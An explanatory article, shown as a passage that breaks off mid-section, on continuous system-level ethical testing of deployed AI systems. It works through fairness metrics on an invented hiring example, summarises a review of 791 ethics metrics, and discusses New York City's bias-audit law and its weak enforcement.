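# Continuous ethical testing of deployed AI systems, and why ethics metrics rarely combine into one method

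## What ethics metrics measure, and what continuous system-level testing means

An ethics metric is a procedure for measuring one ethically relevant quality of an AI system, such as its fairness or its protection of privacy, as a number. Computer scientists have published hundreds of these metrics since the early 2010s. An employer or a bank that runs an AI system has to know more broadly whether the software and the people working with it together treat applicants or customers acceptably, and whether they will still do so in six months, when the vendor has updated the software and different people are applying. Continuous system-level testing means repeatedly testing the whole system, including the people, while it is in use.

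Few published methods offer continuous system-level ethical testing. Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEED-SET*, a method that picks ethical test scenarios for autonomous systems using measured outcomes and people's judgements, write that "frameworks and metrics exist in isolation" and that few approaches unite them in one method "suitable for continuous testing or deployment". This claim is weak evidence on its own, because it appears without a citation in an appendix on related work and introduces the paper's own solution. But others have reached similar conclusions. Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022), in *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, scored published auditing tools against six features of continuous auditing and judged few of them directly suitable. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, held three workshops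 for the US standards agency NIST and reviewed 87 papers. They found broad agreement that deployed systems need monitoring, but best practices, validated methods and even a common terminology were still "nascent". SEED-SET itself only partly meets the requirements of continuous testing, since it assumes that the system does not change during testing.

### A shortlisting tool in a hiring office

Suppose an employer buys a tool that reads job applications, scores them and proposes a shortlist. The software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. Recruiters review the shortlist, add and remove names, and invite some people to interview.

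*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) takes from measurement theory the idea that a measurement assigns a number to a single aspect of an object. The rest of its vocabulary comes from safety engineering and fits the hiring office well. An attribute is an observable property, here how shortlist places are divided between two groups of applicants. A metric puts a number on that attribute, and a criterion is the value beyond which the employer considers the result unacceptable. Once the attribute passes its criterion, the system is in a hazardous state, or hazard, which is a state that can lead to harm. Harm is what a person experiences, in this case losing an interview she should have had.

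A hazard does not always lead to harm. For example, a recruiter may notice a skewed shortlist and correct it before it hurts anyone. Srivastava (2026) points out in *R-BED*, a proposed framework for evaluating deployed systems, that a system can also harm people even when it has no technical fault and behaves exactly as its makers intended.

Rismani and colleagues sort metrics by the part of the system they examine: the data, the model, the model's output, the interaction between user and output, or the full system. A component-level test examines the tool's training data, its model or its proposed shortlist, while a system-level test examines what the tool, the surrounding software, the recruiters and the office's procedures produce together. *Ethics Testing* (Tan, Wang and Li, 2026) uses the phrase "ethics testing" more narrowly, for a mostly component-level method that systematically alters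 harmless prompts to find out whether a generative model will produce harmful content.

### Four fairness metrics on one shortlist

The figures below are invented. "Suitable" means that the applicant would in fact do the job well.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 30 |
| Shortlisted | 50 | 45 |
| Shortlisted and suitable | 40 | 24 |
| Shortlisted but unsuitable | 10 | 21 |

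Let $D=1$ mean that the tool shortlists an applicant, $Y=1$ that the applicant is suitable, and $G$ be the applicant's group. Most fairness definitions require some quantity to be equal between groups. The usual metric is the absolute difference between the two sides of that equality, as *FairlyUncertain* (2024) uses.

The demographic parity difference compares the shares of each group that the tool shortlists:

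$$|P(D=1 \mid G=A) - P(D=1 \mid G=B)|$$

The impact ratio uses the same two shares but divides them, with the most often selected group underneath:

$$\frac{P(D=1 \mid G=B)}{P(D=1 \mid G=A)}$$

Equal error rates, also known as equalized odds, ask whether the tool makes mistakes equally often in both groups. Among suitable people it should shortlist the same share of each group, and likewise among unsuitable people:

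$$P(D=1 \mid Y=y, G=A) = P(D=1 \mid Y=y, G=B), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

Equal predictive value turns the condition around. It starts from the people on the shortlist and asks what share of them are suitable:

$$P(Y=1 \mid D=1, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid D=1, G=B)$$

| Metric | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference | 50/100 = 0.50 | 45/100 = 0.45 | gap 0.05 |
| Impact ratio | 0.50 | 0.45 | ratio 0.90 |
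| Equal error rates, suitable people | 40/50 = 0.80 | 24/30 = 0.80 | gap 0 |
| Equal error rates, unsuitable people | 10/50 = 0.20 | 21/70 = 0.30 | gap 0.10 |
| Equal predictive value | 40/50 = 0.80 | 24/45 = 0.53 | gap 0.27 |

A provider could advertise this tool by citing its perfect result in the third row, while a critic could point to the last row, where four out of five shortlisted people from group A are suitable but only a little more than half of those from group B are. Recruiters who notice this difference may begin to discount every shortlisted person from group B.

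Even the first two metrics can give different impressions of the same data. A five-point gap gives a ratio of 0.90 when the rates are 50% and 45%, but 0.17 when they are 6% and 1%. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey, cites one researcher's advice to avoid ratios because they are harder to interpret.

The first two metrics are much more practical because they need only the tool's decisions. The error rates also require knowing which applicants were suitable, including those the tool rejected, and employers almost never find out how a rejected applicant would have done. This probably partly explains why hiring rules lean on selection rates. But selection rates ignore suitability. In the example, a flawless tool that shortlisted exactly the 50 suitable people in group A and the 30 in group B would have an impact ratio of 0.60. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) makes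 the general point that demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor when the groups' underlying rates differ. Some of the other conflicts between fairness criteria are also mathematically unavoidable. And since all four metrics describe groups, none of them can be used to explain a single decision to the person who received it. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) starts from this limitation.

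The best-known criterion for the impact ratio is the four-fifths rule, from the 1978 US federal guidelines on employee selection. Under the text that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) applies, enforcement agencies will generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, and will generally not regard a higher ratio as such evidence. However, a smaller difference in selection rates can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference may not count if it is based on very few people.

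The rule's legal basis is now uncertain. On 9 June the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive portions of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Researchers also customarily use 0.80 as a threshold, so it is likely to remain in testing practice even if the guidelines are withdrawn.

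### From the shortlist to the interview

The tool's impact ratio is 0.90, so it passes the four-fifths rule. If recruiters then invite 30 of the 50 shortlisted people from group A to interview and 23 of the 45 from group B, the rates are 60% and 51%, a ratio of 0.85, and this stage passes too. But of the original applicants, 30 in 100 from group A and 23 in 100 from group B reached an interview, a ratio of 0.77, so the hiring process as a whole fails even though each stage passes.

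This is the simplest reason for testing at system level, and the 1978 guidelines already reflected it. Under their "bottom line" provision, an employer first examines the total selection process, then examines the individual components if the total shows adverse impact. If it doesn't, agencies usually leave the components alone. This order can miss a badly skewed tool when recruiters happen to compensate for it, and the problem may only show up after those recruiters leave. Rismani and colleagues cite a sensible division between the two kinds of test, in which system-level results reveal harms in deployment and component-level results help to find their causes.

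The hiring office is typical. *Beyond Fairness Metrics* (Chen, Storchan and Kurshan, 2021) observes that most AI systems are only components of wider human and business processes. It adds that explanations meant to help staff judge a model's advice can lead them to rely on it too much. Tests of the model alone would not detect this. They miss even more in newer systems, where a language model can use tools and carry out actions. Srivastava gives the example of a model that scores well on a benchmark and then receives access to a tool that moves money, with an approval step that reviewers treat as a formality.

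### Privacy, transparency and energy

Fairness metrics at least resemble one another. Metrics for other qualities do not.

For privacy a standard metric is epsilon, the parameter of differential privacy, often called the privacy budget. Suppose the provider trains its model on the records of past applicants, with some random noise added during training. Imagine two training runs, one on data that includes a certain person's record and one on the same data without it. Epsilon limits how much the probability of any result can differ between them:

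$$P(M(x) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P(M(x') \in S)$$

Here $M$ is the training procedure, $x$ and $x'$ are any two datasets that differ in one record, and $S$ is any set of possible results. At $\varepsilon = 0$, the person's record makes no difference. At $\varepsilon = 1$, it can change a probability by a factor of at most about 2.7, and at $\varepsilon = 5$ by a factor of at most about 148, which is a weak guarantee. Engineers calculate epsilon from the training procedure and the noise in it, and it cannot be determined from the shortlist.

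Fidelity is a metric for transparency. Providers often explain a complicated model with a simpler one that imitates it. For a hiring tool, the simpler model might be a few rules about qualifications and years of experience. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the two models reach the same decision. If the rules agree with the tool on 184 of 200 applicants, fidelity is 0.92. Fidelity does not measure whether a rejected applicant can understand the rules.

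A metric for environmental impact can simply measure energy use, which is power multiplied by time. A server that draws 500 watts for two hours while it scores the 200 applications uses one kilowatt-hour, or five watt-hours per application. Some metrics count greenhouse gas emissions instead, including the embodied emissions from making the hardware.

The tool might have an impact ratio of 0.90, an epsilon of 1, a fidelity of 0.92 and an energy use of 1 kilowatt-hour. The impact ratio is a ratio of two rates and should be close to 1. Fidelity is a share of matching decisions and should be high. Epsilon, the logarithm of a limit on probabilities, and energy use, a physical quantity, should both be low. Only the impact ratio has a widely known criterion.

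### Testing once, repeatedly and continuously

A point-in-time audit examines a system as it was on one date or over one closed period. For example, an auditor might compute the impact ratios for last year's applications and sign a report. A repeated audit does this at fixed intervals. Minkkinen and colleagues note that a system that complies on one date may not comply later. If the audit takes place every January and the provider changes the model in February, the change affects applicants for eleven months before anyone measures it.

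Drift is change over time in a system's inputs, behaviour or results. One source is the provider's updates, and *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) treats audit evidence as expired after each update. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds other sources, including shifting data, users who adapt to the system's outputs, and unforeseen uses. Yet most evaluation takes place before deployment.

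The idea of continuous auditing comes from accounting and dates from 1989. Minkkinen and colleagues quote a later definition of it as a nearly real-time electronic system that checks defined objects against preset criteria and reports deviations to the auditor. Rao and colleagues define monitoring more loosely, as any type of measurement once a system is in at least partial operation. Under either definition, the process can end once someone receives the result. Srivastava notes that testing and monitoring do not by themselves determine whether to restrict, repair or stop a system.

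Continuous testing therefore needs a schedule, a criterion and a response, all settled beforehand. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) similarly requires an audit to state what it monitors, how often, and what change should trigger further investigation. The hiring office could compute the impact ratio from application to interview on the first of each month and within a week of any new version from the provider. A result below 0.80 would count as a failure, and recruiters would then read every application themselves until someone found the cause.

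Continuous testing can take place at intervals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes matching the interval to how fast things change, from yearly or half-yearly reviews to automated monitoring of fast-changing matters such as a system's configuration. Continuous testing is not always system-level. An automatic alarm on the tool's scores is continuous but examines only one component, while a researcher who follows a single year's applicants through to the interview carries out a system-level audit, but at only one point in time. Employers need testing that is both continuous and system-level, a combination that Parashar and colleagues found missing.

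Testing more often has drawbacks. Each test covers fewer cases, so a single decision can change the result. If ten people from each group apply in a month and the tool shortlists five from group A and four from group B, the ratio is 0.80 and the tool passes. If it shortlists one fewer from group B, the ratio is 0.60 and it fails. The 1978 guidelines allow for evidence from a longer period when numbers are this small, but a longer period also delays the discovery of any problem. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists practical demands, such as monitoring infrastructure, scarce specialist skills and the secure handling of large volumes of sensitive data. It also raises the possibility of an infinite regress, because automated auditing tools need oversight too.

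## A review of 791 published ethics metrics

The main count of published ethics metrics comes from an October 2025 review by Rismani and colleagues, which is also the source of the terms "attributes", "criteria" and "hazards" in the hiring example. They collected 791 metrics from 257 papers to find out which parts of an AI system computer scientists examine when measuring ethics, and which harms the results could help anticipate. Fewer than 30 of the metrics apply to a full system, and most of those concern energy use and emissions.

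### How the researchers collected and coded the metrics

Rismani, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems*, based their search on eleven ethical principles that Jobin and colleagues had drawn in 2019 from AI ethics guidelines around the world: fairness, transparency, trust, privacy, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good), responsibility, freedom and autonomy, sustainability, solidarity, and dignity. The team tried 108 search queries and settled on 22, which returned 1,074 papers from the ACM Digital Library and 603 from IEEE, two large publishers of computing research. They found another 310 papers through reference lists, some from machine-learning conferences outside those databases, and three experts suggested 40 more. After removing duplicates, the team screened 1,618 titles and abstracts, read 593 papers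 in full and kept 257. Each paper had to be peer-reviewed and explain how its metric works. The team excluded metrics for embodied systems, such as self-driving cars.

The team recorded each metric's principle, the component it examines and the type of assessment, which could be a mathematical formula, a statistic, observed behaviour or people's answers to questions. They then added the attribute, any criterion, the hazard and one or two types of harm. The harm types come from an earlier taxonomy of five. Allocative harm is a loss of money or opportunity, and representational harm is the reinforcement of stereotypes and unjust hierarchies. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some groups. Interpersonal harm includes lost privacy and lost control over one's own choices, while social system harm covers large-scale effects such as environmental damage.

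### Demographic parity, from output to harm

Rismani and colleagues illustrate their coding with demographic parity. The right-hand column applies the same steps to the invented shortlist from the hiring office.

| Step | In the review | In the hiring office |
|---|---|---|
| Component | The system's output | The proposed shortlist |
| Attribute | Distribution of the output | How shortlist places divide between groups A and B |
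| Metric | Comparison of positive decision rates | 50% against 45%, a gap of 0.05 |
| Criterion | Equal rates across groups | A gap of 0 |
| Hazard | Disparate distribution of output | Group B gets a smaller share of places |
| Harm | Allocative, such as a refused loan; secondarily representational | A suitable person from group B misses an interview |

The criterion is hard to use because two groups almost never have exactly equal rates. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that parity is rarely feasible or expected, so practitioners rely on judgement or a rule of thumb such as the four-fifths rule. The shortlist passes that rule but violates strict parity, so whether the office has a hazard depends on which criterion it picked.

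The step from hazard to harm is usually an assumption. The review includes the impact ratio, which computer scientists often call disparate impact, with loan approvals as the example and a survey by Besse and colleagues as the source. The preprint of that survey, *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2020), computed the ratio on the Adult income data, a standard set of US census records that researchers use to practise predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. This is reasonable for a tutorial, but nobody in those records was applying for a loan. The calculation can show that a model's predictions favour one group, but the reader has to assume that a lender refused someone a loan as a result.

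### Which principles and components the metrics cover

Four principles account for about 90% of the metrics.

| Principle | Metrics | Share of 791 | Where the metrics concentrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 | 46.4% | Model or output (87.5%) |
| Transparency | 167 | 21.1% | Model or output (67.7%) |
| Privacy | 112 | 14.2% | Data (63.4%) |
| Trust | 84 | 10.6% | Interaction between user and output (96.4%) |

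The other seven principles account for the remaining tenth. Across all principles, 57.3% of the metrics assess the model, 42.6% the output, 25.4% the interaction between user and output, and 16.2% the data. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one metric can assess several components.

Few of the 791 metrics examine full systems. Of the 17 sustainability metrics, 15 do, and Rismani and colleagues write that these make up most of the full-system metrics in the collection. The total must therefore be below 30, or less than 4% of the collection. An employer can choose from hundreds of ways to test a shortlisting tool, but would find very few for testing a whole hiring process, and most of those would measure sustainability, such as electricity use.

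Interaction metrics come closest to what the employer needs. The acceptance rate, for example, counts how often users follow the system's suggestions, which could reveal that recruiters are approving every shortlist without reading it. Many others are questionnaires. In total, 137 metrics (17.3%) rely on people's own reports, and Rismani and colleagues found it hard to tell which hazards these metrics indicate. A recruiter who reports great trust in the tool may have a good tool or may be relying too much on a bad one. A few metrics connect several components. For example, MARS-Gym, a test environment for recommender systems in online marketplaces, traces how sensitive inputs influence the model's decisions and then its outputs.

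The metrics are spread more evenly across types of harm: 29.2% relate to interpersonal harm, 25.9% to social system harm, 25.0% to allocative harm, 13.1% to representational harm and 6.7% to quality-of-service harm. Within each type, though, the range of hazards is narrow. All the social system metrics concern either environmental damage or a loss of information, such as users being unable to understand a model, and none concern political or cultural harm. The labels also follow the framing of the original papers, so the same gap in model performance can count as allocative harm in one paper and quality-of-service harm in another. The percentages therefore partly reflect the researchers' concerns.

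### Missing criteria, unobserved harm and little monitoring

Only 213 of the metrics (26.9%) have an explicit criterion. Most of these are fairness metrics that require some form of parity, and few of the papers discuss where a threshold should lie. Some transparency papers state that good explanations should be sparse or stable, but a tester would have to decide how sparse or how stable before failing a system on that basis. Rismani and colleagues note that not every metric needs a criterion and that sensible thresholds vary with the application, the users and the tolerance for risk. This is a fair defence of researchers who publish a metric for general use, but it leaves the employer to choose a threshold with little guidance.

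The review found no case in which researchers had empirically traced a component-level measurement to a harm that users experienced. The HONEST score, for instance, is the proportion of a language model's sentence completions that contain offensive content. It describes a hazard adequately but doesn't show who read the sentences or how they were affected. An older, separate criticism is that some metrics do not measure the concept they are named after.

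The collection consists of papers that propose or apply metrics, so it supports only the conclusion that people who publish ethics metrics rarely check them against harm. Someone in another field may have done so. The collection would probably not include a sociologist's interviews with rejected applicants, or a doctor's follow-up of patients whom an algorithm had turned down for treatment.

Only a few of the papers discussed how their metrics could support long-term monitoring, and those tracked energy use or carbon emissions through training and deployment. Energy use suits this kind of monitoring because it can be metered continuously and kilowatt-hours can be added together. An employer could also recompute an impact ratio every month, but the papers give no guidance on how often to do it, how many applicants are needed or how large a change should cause concern.

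The claim that no other paper discussed monitoring may be slightly too strong. Rismani and colleagues mention, as an example from their dataset, a 2022 paper by Lewis and colleagues about detecting drift in machine-learning systems already in production. It contributes two metrics that compare statistical distributions, a standard way to detect that a system's inputs have changed. A handful of such papers would hardly change the overall finding.

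### How reliable the numbers are

Much of the coding depends on judgement. Two researchers independently assigned harms to the first 100 metrics and discussed their differences, then the lead researcher coded most of the rest. Another team might have drawn the boundaries between hazards differently, or divided the 257 papers into more or fewer than 791 metrics. The dataset paper gives slightly different shares for the four main principles (45.0%, 20.5%, 14.0% and 10.3%), perhaps because they are shares of all principle labels, and 23 metrics have more than one label. These differences are unlikely to raise the 27% figure above half.

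The choice of sources matters more, because the databases cover computing and so probably underrepresent metrics from medicine, law or the social sciences. A wider search is possible. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* reviewed only one principle in one field, but it searched the medical database PubMed and two preprint servers as well as ACM and IEEE, up to October 2024. The review of 791 metrics also excluded embodied systems, so it contains little information about testing drones or self-driving cars.

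The most serious limit is that the database search only covered papers up to 15 August 2023, less than nine months after the release of ChatGPT. Peer review also delays publication, so the collection mostly describes how researchers evaluated systems built for one purpose, such as scoring loan applications. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge this focus and expect general-purpose models to be harder to assess.

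### Newer inventories of language models and agents

Several inventories from 2025 and 2026 cover what the review missed, although they count papers, benchmarks or company reports instead of individual ethics metrics. Their findings on monitoring confirm the review's. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) examined 84 papers from 2023 to 2025 on evaluating AI agents, which plan and use tools with limited human intervention. Technical metrics appeared in 83% of the papers and human-centred ones, such as trust or fit with people's work, in 30%. Only 5%, about four papers, considered change over time. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), no benchmark yet tests whether an agent's goals drift during sustained operation, and two widely used agent benchmarks consist of short episodes,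 whereas real deployments can last for days.

Safety benchmarks have a similar problem with criteria. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of these standardised tests and found that 79% mainly report pass or fail rates. A benchmark can have a pass mark for each answer but no criterion for the system, so it can report that a model failed on 6% of prompts without indicating whether 6% is acceptable. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those give a principled justification for the distinction. Most also test a narrow range of behaviour: 81% cover only risks that researchers already knew about, 89% use fixed data, and 68% test single exchanges instead of conversations.

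Yu and colleagues also try to move from a test score towards harm, by accounting for how often people make a given kind of request:

$$\text{calibrated frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

In the paper's example, the model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those about sexual content, so its failure rate was about seven times higher for sexual content. But self-harm came up in about 0.05% of real queries and sexual content in 5.9%. The formula therefore gives about 1 failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 900 for sexual content, roughly 800 times as many. The paper reports a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its formula. The formula improves on the raw scores, but it only estimates exposure and does not account for the fact that one bad answer about self-harm may do far more damage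 than one about sex.

Some newer work does supply criteria. Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, convert each metric's result into one of five bands, from "unacceptable" to "excellent". They also set hard limits. For example, an agent whose unsafe-action rate reaches 0.20 automatically gets the lowest band for safety. A rate of 0.19 does not trigger that rule, which seems lenient for any system that can spend money or delete files. They have not yet validated the framework in deployments, so these thresholds are still proposals.

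Reporting on energy and carbon has declined, even though this is the one area where the 2025 review found metrics that follow a system over time. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 reports that developers released with their models, and 248 later sources, on how fully they report on seven social impacts, from 0 for nothing to 3 for a detailed evaluation. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64, but part of that gap probably comes from the sampling, because the researchers found outside studies by searching for evaluations of these topics. Sampling less easily explains the decline in scores for environmental costs, from an average of 2.25 for the four models from the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven from the third quarter of 2025. One developer told the researchers that the environment had become "a touchy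 subject" and that companies preferred to report nothing.

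## Two legal duties: New York City's yearly audit and the EU's continuing monitoring

Researchers who publish ethics metrics seldom explain how often to apply them or what to do about a bad result, so employers may look to the law. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools. The EU's AI Act requires providers of such tools to monitor them for as long as customers use them. Continuous testing needs a schedule, a criterion and a response. New York's law sets a schedule and a metric, but no criterion or response. The AI Act includes a response but no fairness metric or criterion, and its monitoring duties will not apply to hiring tools until December 2027.

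### Which tools the New York law covers

Under the New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, a company or recruitment agency may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

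The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that last condition narrowly. The condition is met only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of its staff.

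Whether an employer needs an audit therefore depends on how its recruiters use the software as well as on the software itself. An employer that simply follows the tool's ranking needs an audit, while one that buys the same tool but gives its score the same weight as work experience does not, and applicants have no way to tell which employer is which.

### What the auditor calculates and the employer publishes

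For a tool that selects or classifies applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The auditor does this separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. These rows come from the city's own worked example:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47% | 0.979 |
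| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The combined categories are useful because a tool can treat men and women alike overall and still disadvantage women of one ethnic group. In the city's example, only the last ratio is below 0.80. But those 17 women make up less than 1% of the applicants, and an auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any category below 2% if the summary explains why and still reports the category's size and selection rate.

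If a tool scores applicants, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and compares the share of each group above it. This cutoff can differ a lot from the one the employer uses. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply and 50 from each group score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them come from group A, the interview rates are 16% and 4%. The ratio for interviews is then 0.25, which the required calculation does not measure.

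The employer must publish a summary on its website that gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each category, the rates and the ratios. The summary must also give the number of people whose sex or race is unknown and the date the employer started using the tool. The employer must notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, although the employer does not have to offer one.

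### What the yearly audit leaves out

Local Law 144 sets no consequence for a bad audit result. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), which gives official answers to common questions, confirms that the law "does not require any specific actions" after an audit. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144, though it might well be violating other laws against discrimination.

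This gives employers a reason not to publish. A low ratio on a public website could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case. An employer that doesn't publish risks a civil penalty of at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and point out that a discrimination case can cost far more.

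The law also leaves out much of the hiring process. It does not apply to software that searches a database of résumés, contacts potential candidates or invites applications, because the people involved have not yet applied for a specific job. A tool could therefore invite twice as many men as women to apply without being audited, and a second tool that screens the applicants could still have perfect impact ratios.

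The rules are less clear about what happens after the tool produces its output. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that they do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone, the whole decision process or some part of it. The city's definition of a selection rate adds to the confusion, because its example counts people "selected for an interview after use of an AEDT", the law's abbreviation for a covered tool. In the hiring office, an auditor could arguably report either 0.90, for the shortlist, or 0.77, for the route from application to interview, and only the second figure would alert anyone to a problem.

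The law also does not account for drift within the year. Neither its text nor the city's final rule requires a new audit when the vendor changes the tool. Auditors must normally use historical data, meaning records of real applicants, but they may pool records from several employers. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adds that the employers whose data is pooled need not be hiring for the same kind of job. If there is too little historical data, auditors may use test data, for which the department has set no requirements.

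### What employers have published

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 Cornell University students to search for audits as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, with 11 employers publishing both.

The study does not show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer without a published audit may not use hiring software, or may believe the law does not cover its use of the software. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have published a report that the students did not find, or sent its notices by email. It may also have paid for an audit and kept the results private. Only some of these are breaches, and an outsider cannot tell which explanation applies. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".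 Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply, but they cannot calculate a rate of non-compliance because they do not know how many employers the law covers.

The team also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent warehouses or restaurants.

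Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for much longer, spending hundreds of hours over about 18 months to collect 44 reports containing 116 separate audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 published impact ratios were below 0.80, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. These findings can be compatible because an audit in the city's full format contains 23 ratios. If 2.3% of all ratios were below 0.80 and they occurred independently, about 42% of audits would contain at least one. Ratios within an audit are not independent, but the calculation shows that an employer can truthfully describe nearly all its ratios as acceptable while a critic truthfully describes the same audit as showing possible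 adverse impact. The law has no criterion for deciding which of them is right.

Both samples are also probably too favourable, since they contain only what employers chose to publish. People in the audit industry, interviewed for a companion study to *Null Compliance*, said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit providers had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

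Missing data makes even the published ratios uncertain. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants. To find out how much this could matter, they calculated how far a group's selection rate would move if every unknown applicant belonged to that group:

$$\frac{s}{n+x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

Here $n$ is the number of applicants known to belong to the group, $s$ is how many of them the tool selected, and $x$ is the number of unknown applicants. The lower limit applies if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit applies if it selected them all.

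In the hiring office, the tool shortlisted 45 of 100 applicants from group B and 50 of 100 from group A. If another 20 applicants did not state their group and all of them belonged to group B, that group's rate could be anywhere from 45/120, or 37.5%, to 65/120, or 54.2%. Dividing by group A's 50% gives an impact ratio between 0.75 and 1.08, so the reported 0.90 is no longer a clear pass. By this calculation, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption behind it is unlikely to hold. If the unknown applicants instead divide between groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure is 28%.

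About 16% of the reports used test data, and some of these contain no information about how the tool treats real people. In one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Auditors also calculated the ratio defined in the law in different ways. In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate.

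The yearly schedule has not produced a usable record of change either. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools. Several of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones, and some employers or auditors erased the old report by posting the new one at the same web address. Even a reader who found both reports could not tell, without version numbers, whether a different ratio came from a new model or from different applicants.

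### Weak enforcement by the city

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's December 2025 report called it "ineffective", according to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department depended on complaints, but 75% of the state auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline never reached it. City staff had found one problem in their review of 32 companies' published audits, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

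The department received very few complaints, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), and did not check why. There were probably few complaints partly because the city asks for the name and type of the tool, which an applicant who never received a notice would rarely know.

The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which include better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. The first two years may therefore be a poor guide to how the law works with serious enforcement. Better enforcement would lead to more published audits, but it would not add a criterion or extend the audit to the rest of the hiring process. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 borrows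 parts of New York's framework, but it relies on notices and does not require bias audits.

### Passing in aggregate and failing for individual jobs

Gerchick and colleagues noticed that several employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer, had posted audits that seemed to use results from the same analyses of one vendor's tools. The rules on pooled data may allow this, but the largest study of a hiring vendor's decisions suggests that pooling can hide a lot.

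*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played short computer games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed, and a model for each job then either recommended them or did not. Employers typically rejected applicants the model did not recommend.

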